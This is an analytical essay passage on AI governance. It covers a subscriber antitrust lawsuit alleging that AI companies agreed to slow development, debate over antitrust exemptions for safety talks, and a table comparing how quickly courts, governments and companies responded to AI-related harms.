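Competition law forbids companies from agreeing to limit what they sell. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI under it. The subscribers cite the companies' public support for slowing AI development as evidence of an illegal agreement, according to the Associated Press report *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*.

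An agreement between AI companies to slow down may be hard to prove. Executives who say similar things in public have not necessarily agreed to do anything, and their companies kept releasing new models. But if the companies did sign a pact, good intentions might not protect them from antitrust law. In 1978 a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the US Supreme Court, arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The court rejected that defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

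Antitrust law protects customers in most markets, but it may prevent AI companies from being careful together. A company that pauses alone loses customers to the others, and if all of them agree to pause, they may be breaking the law. In the Pentagon dispute, Anthropic's limits on surveillance would have been much harder to reject if every leading supplier had insisted on them, but a joint refusal to sell on other terms could have led to an antitrust suit.

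Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts quoted in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is sensible, because companies allowed to discuss a slowdown in private could also use the meeting to fix prices or shut out smaller rivals. It would be safer for the companies to openly ask Congress to impose the same limit on all of them, since American law generally allows competitors to lobby together for a rule. A regulator could then enforce the limit even on companies that never wanted it.

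### Learning, or acting too late

The table compares how long some of these actions took.

| Action | From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trump and Hegseth penalise Anthropic | Its public refusal | The ban | 1 day |
| Lin suspends the measures | The ban | Her first order | 27 days |
| AI companies hire outside auditors | Signing of the Accord | The deadline | 3 months |
| The appeals court rules on the designation | The lawsuit | The 2-1 decision | 6½ months |
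| Authors win compensation | The lawsuit | Final approval | 23 months |
| The EU regulates high-risk AI | The first proposal | The new start date | 6 years 8 months |

On a hopeful reading, this record gives people who want to reform institutions something to build on. Most of these institutions were dealing with problems that barely existed five years ago, and they responded after things went wrong, much as Danzig expected. Authors won compensation, a judge stopped a president's order within a month, and AI became an issue in a national election. State legislators acted before Congress did. A California law passed in September 2025 requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

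A pessimist would answer that the penalties dealt with known harms after they happened. Authors received their settlement years after the copying, and Character.AI collapsed after children died. Rules that try to prevent new harms are mostly voluntary, postponed or still in draft. California's law is binding, but its fines are capped at $1 million per violation, which means little to a company worth more than a trillion dollars. A president took the fastest action in the table, against a company that wanted limits on his government.

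Both readings are partly right, and which one matters more depends on the harm. A court can make a company pay an author for a copied book five years later and leave her roughly as well off as she would have been. Nobody can do the same for a country after a coup, or for people whose votes no longer affect the government. The record is therefore fairly encouraging about harms that victims can identify and survive, as long as the company still has money. It is much less encouraging about harms that would also damage the courts and elections needed to remedy them.

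The Accord's first deadline, on 31 December, will show whether the companies keep a promise that requires little of them. A better test will come when an auditor advises a company to delay a model when rivals are about to release theirs, advice the company can ignore because the scheme is voluntary.
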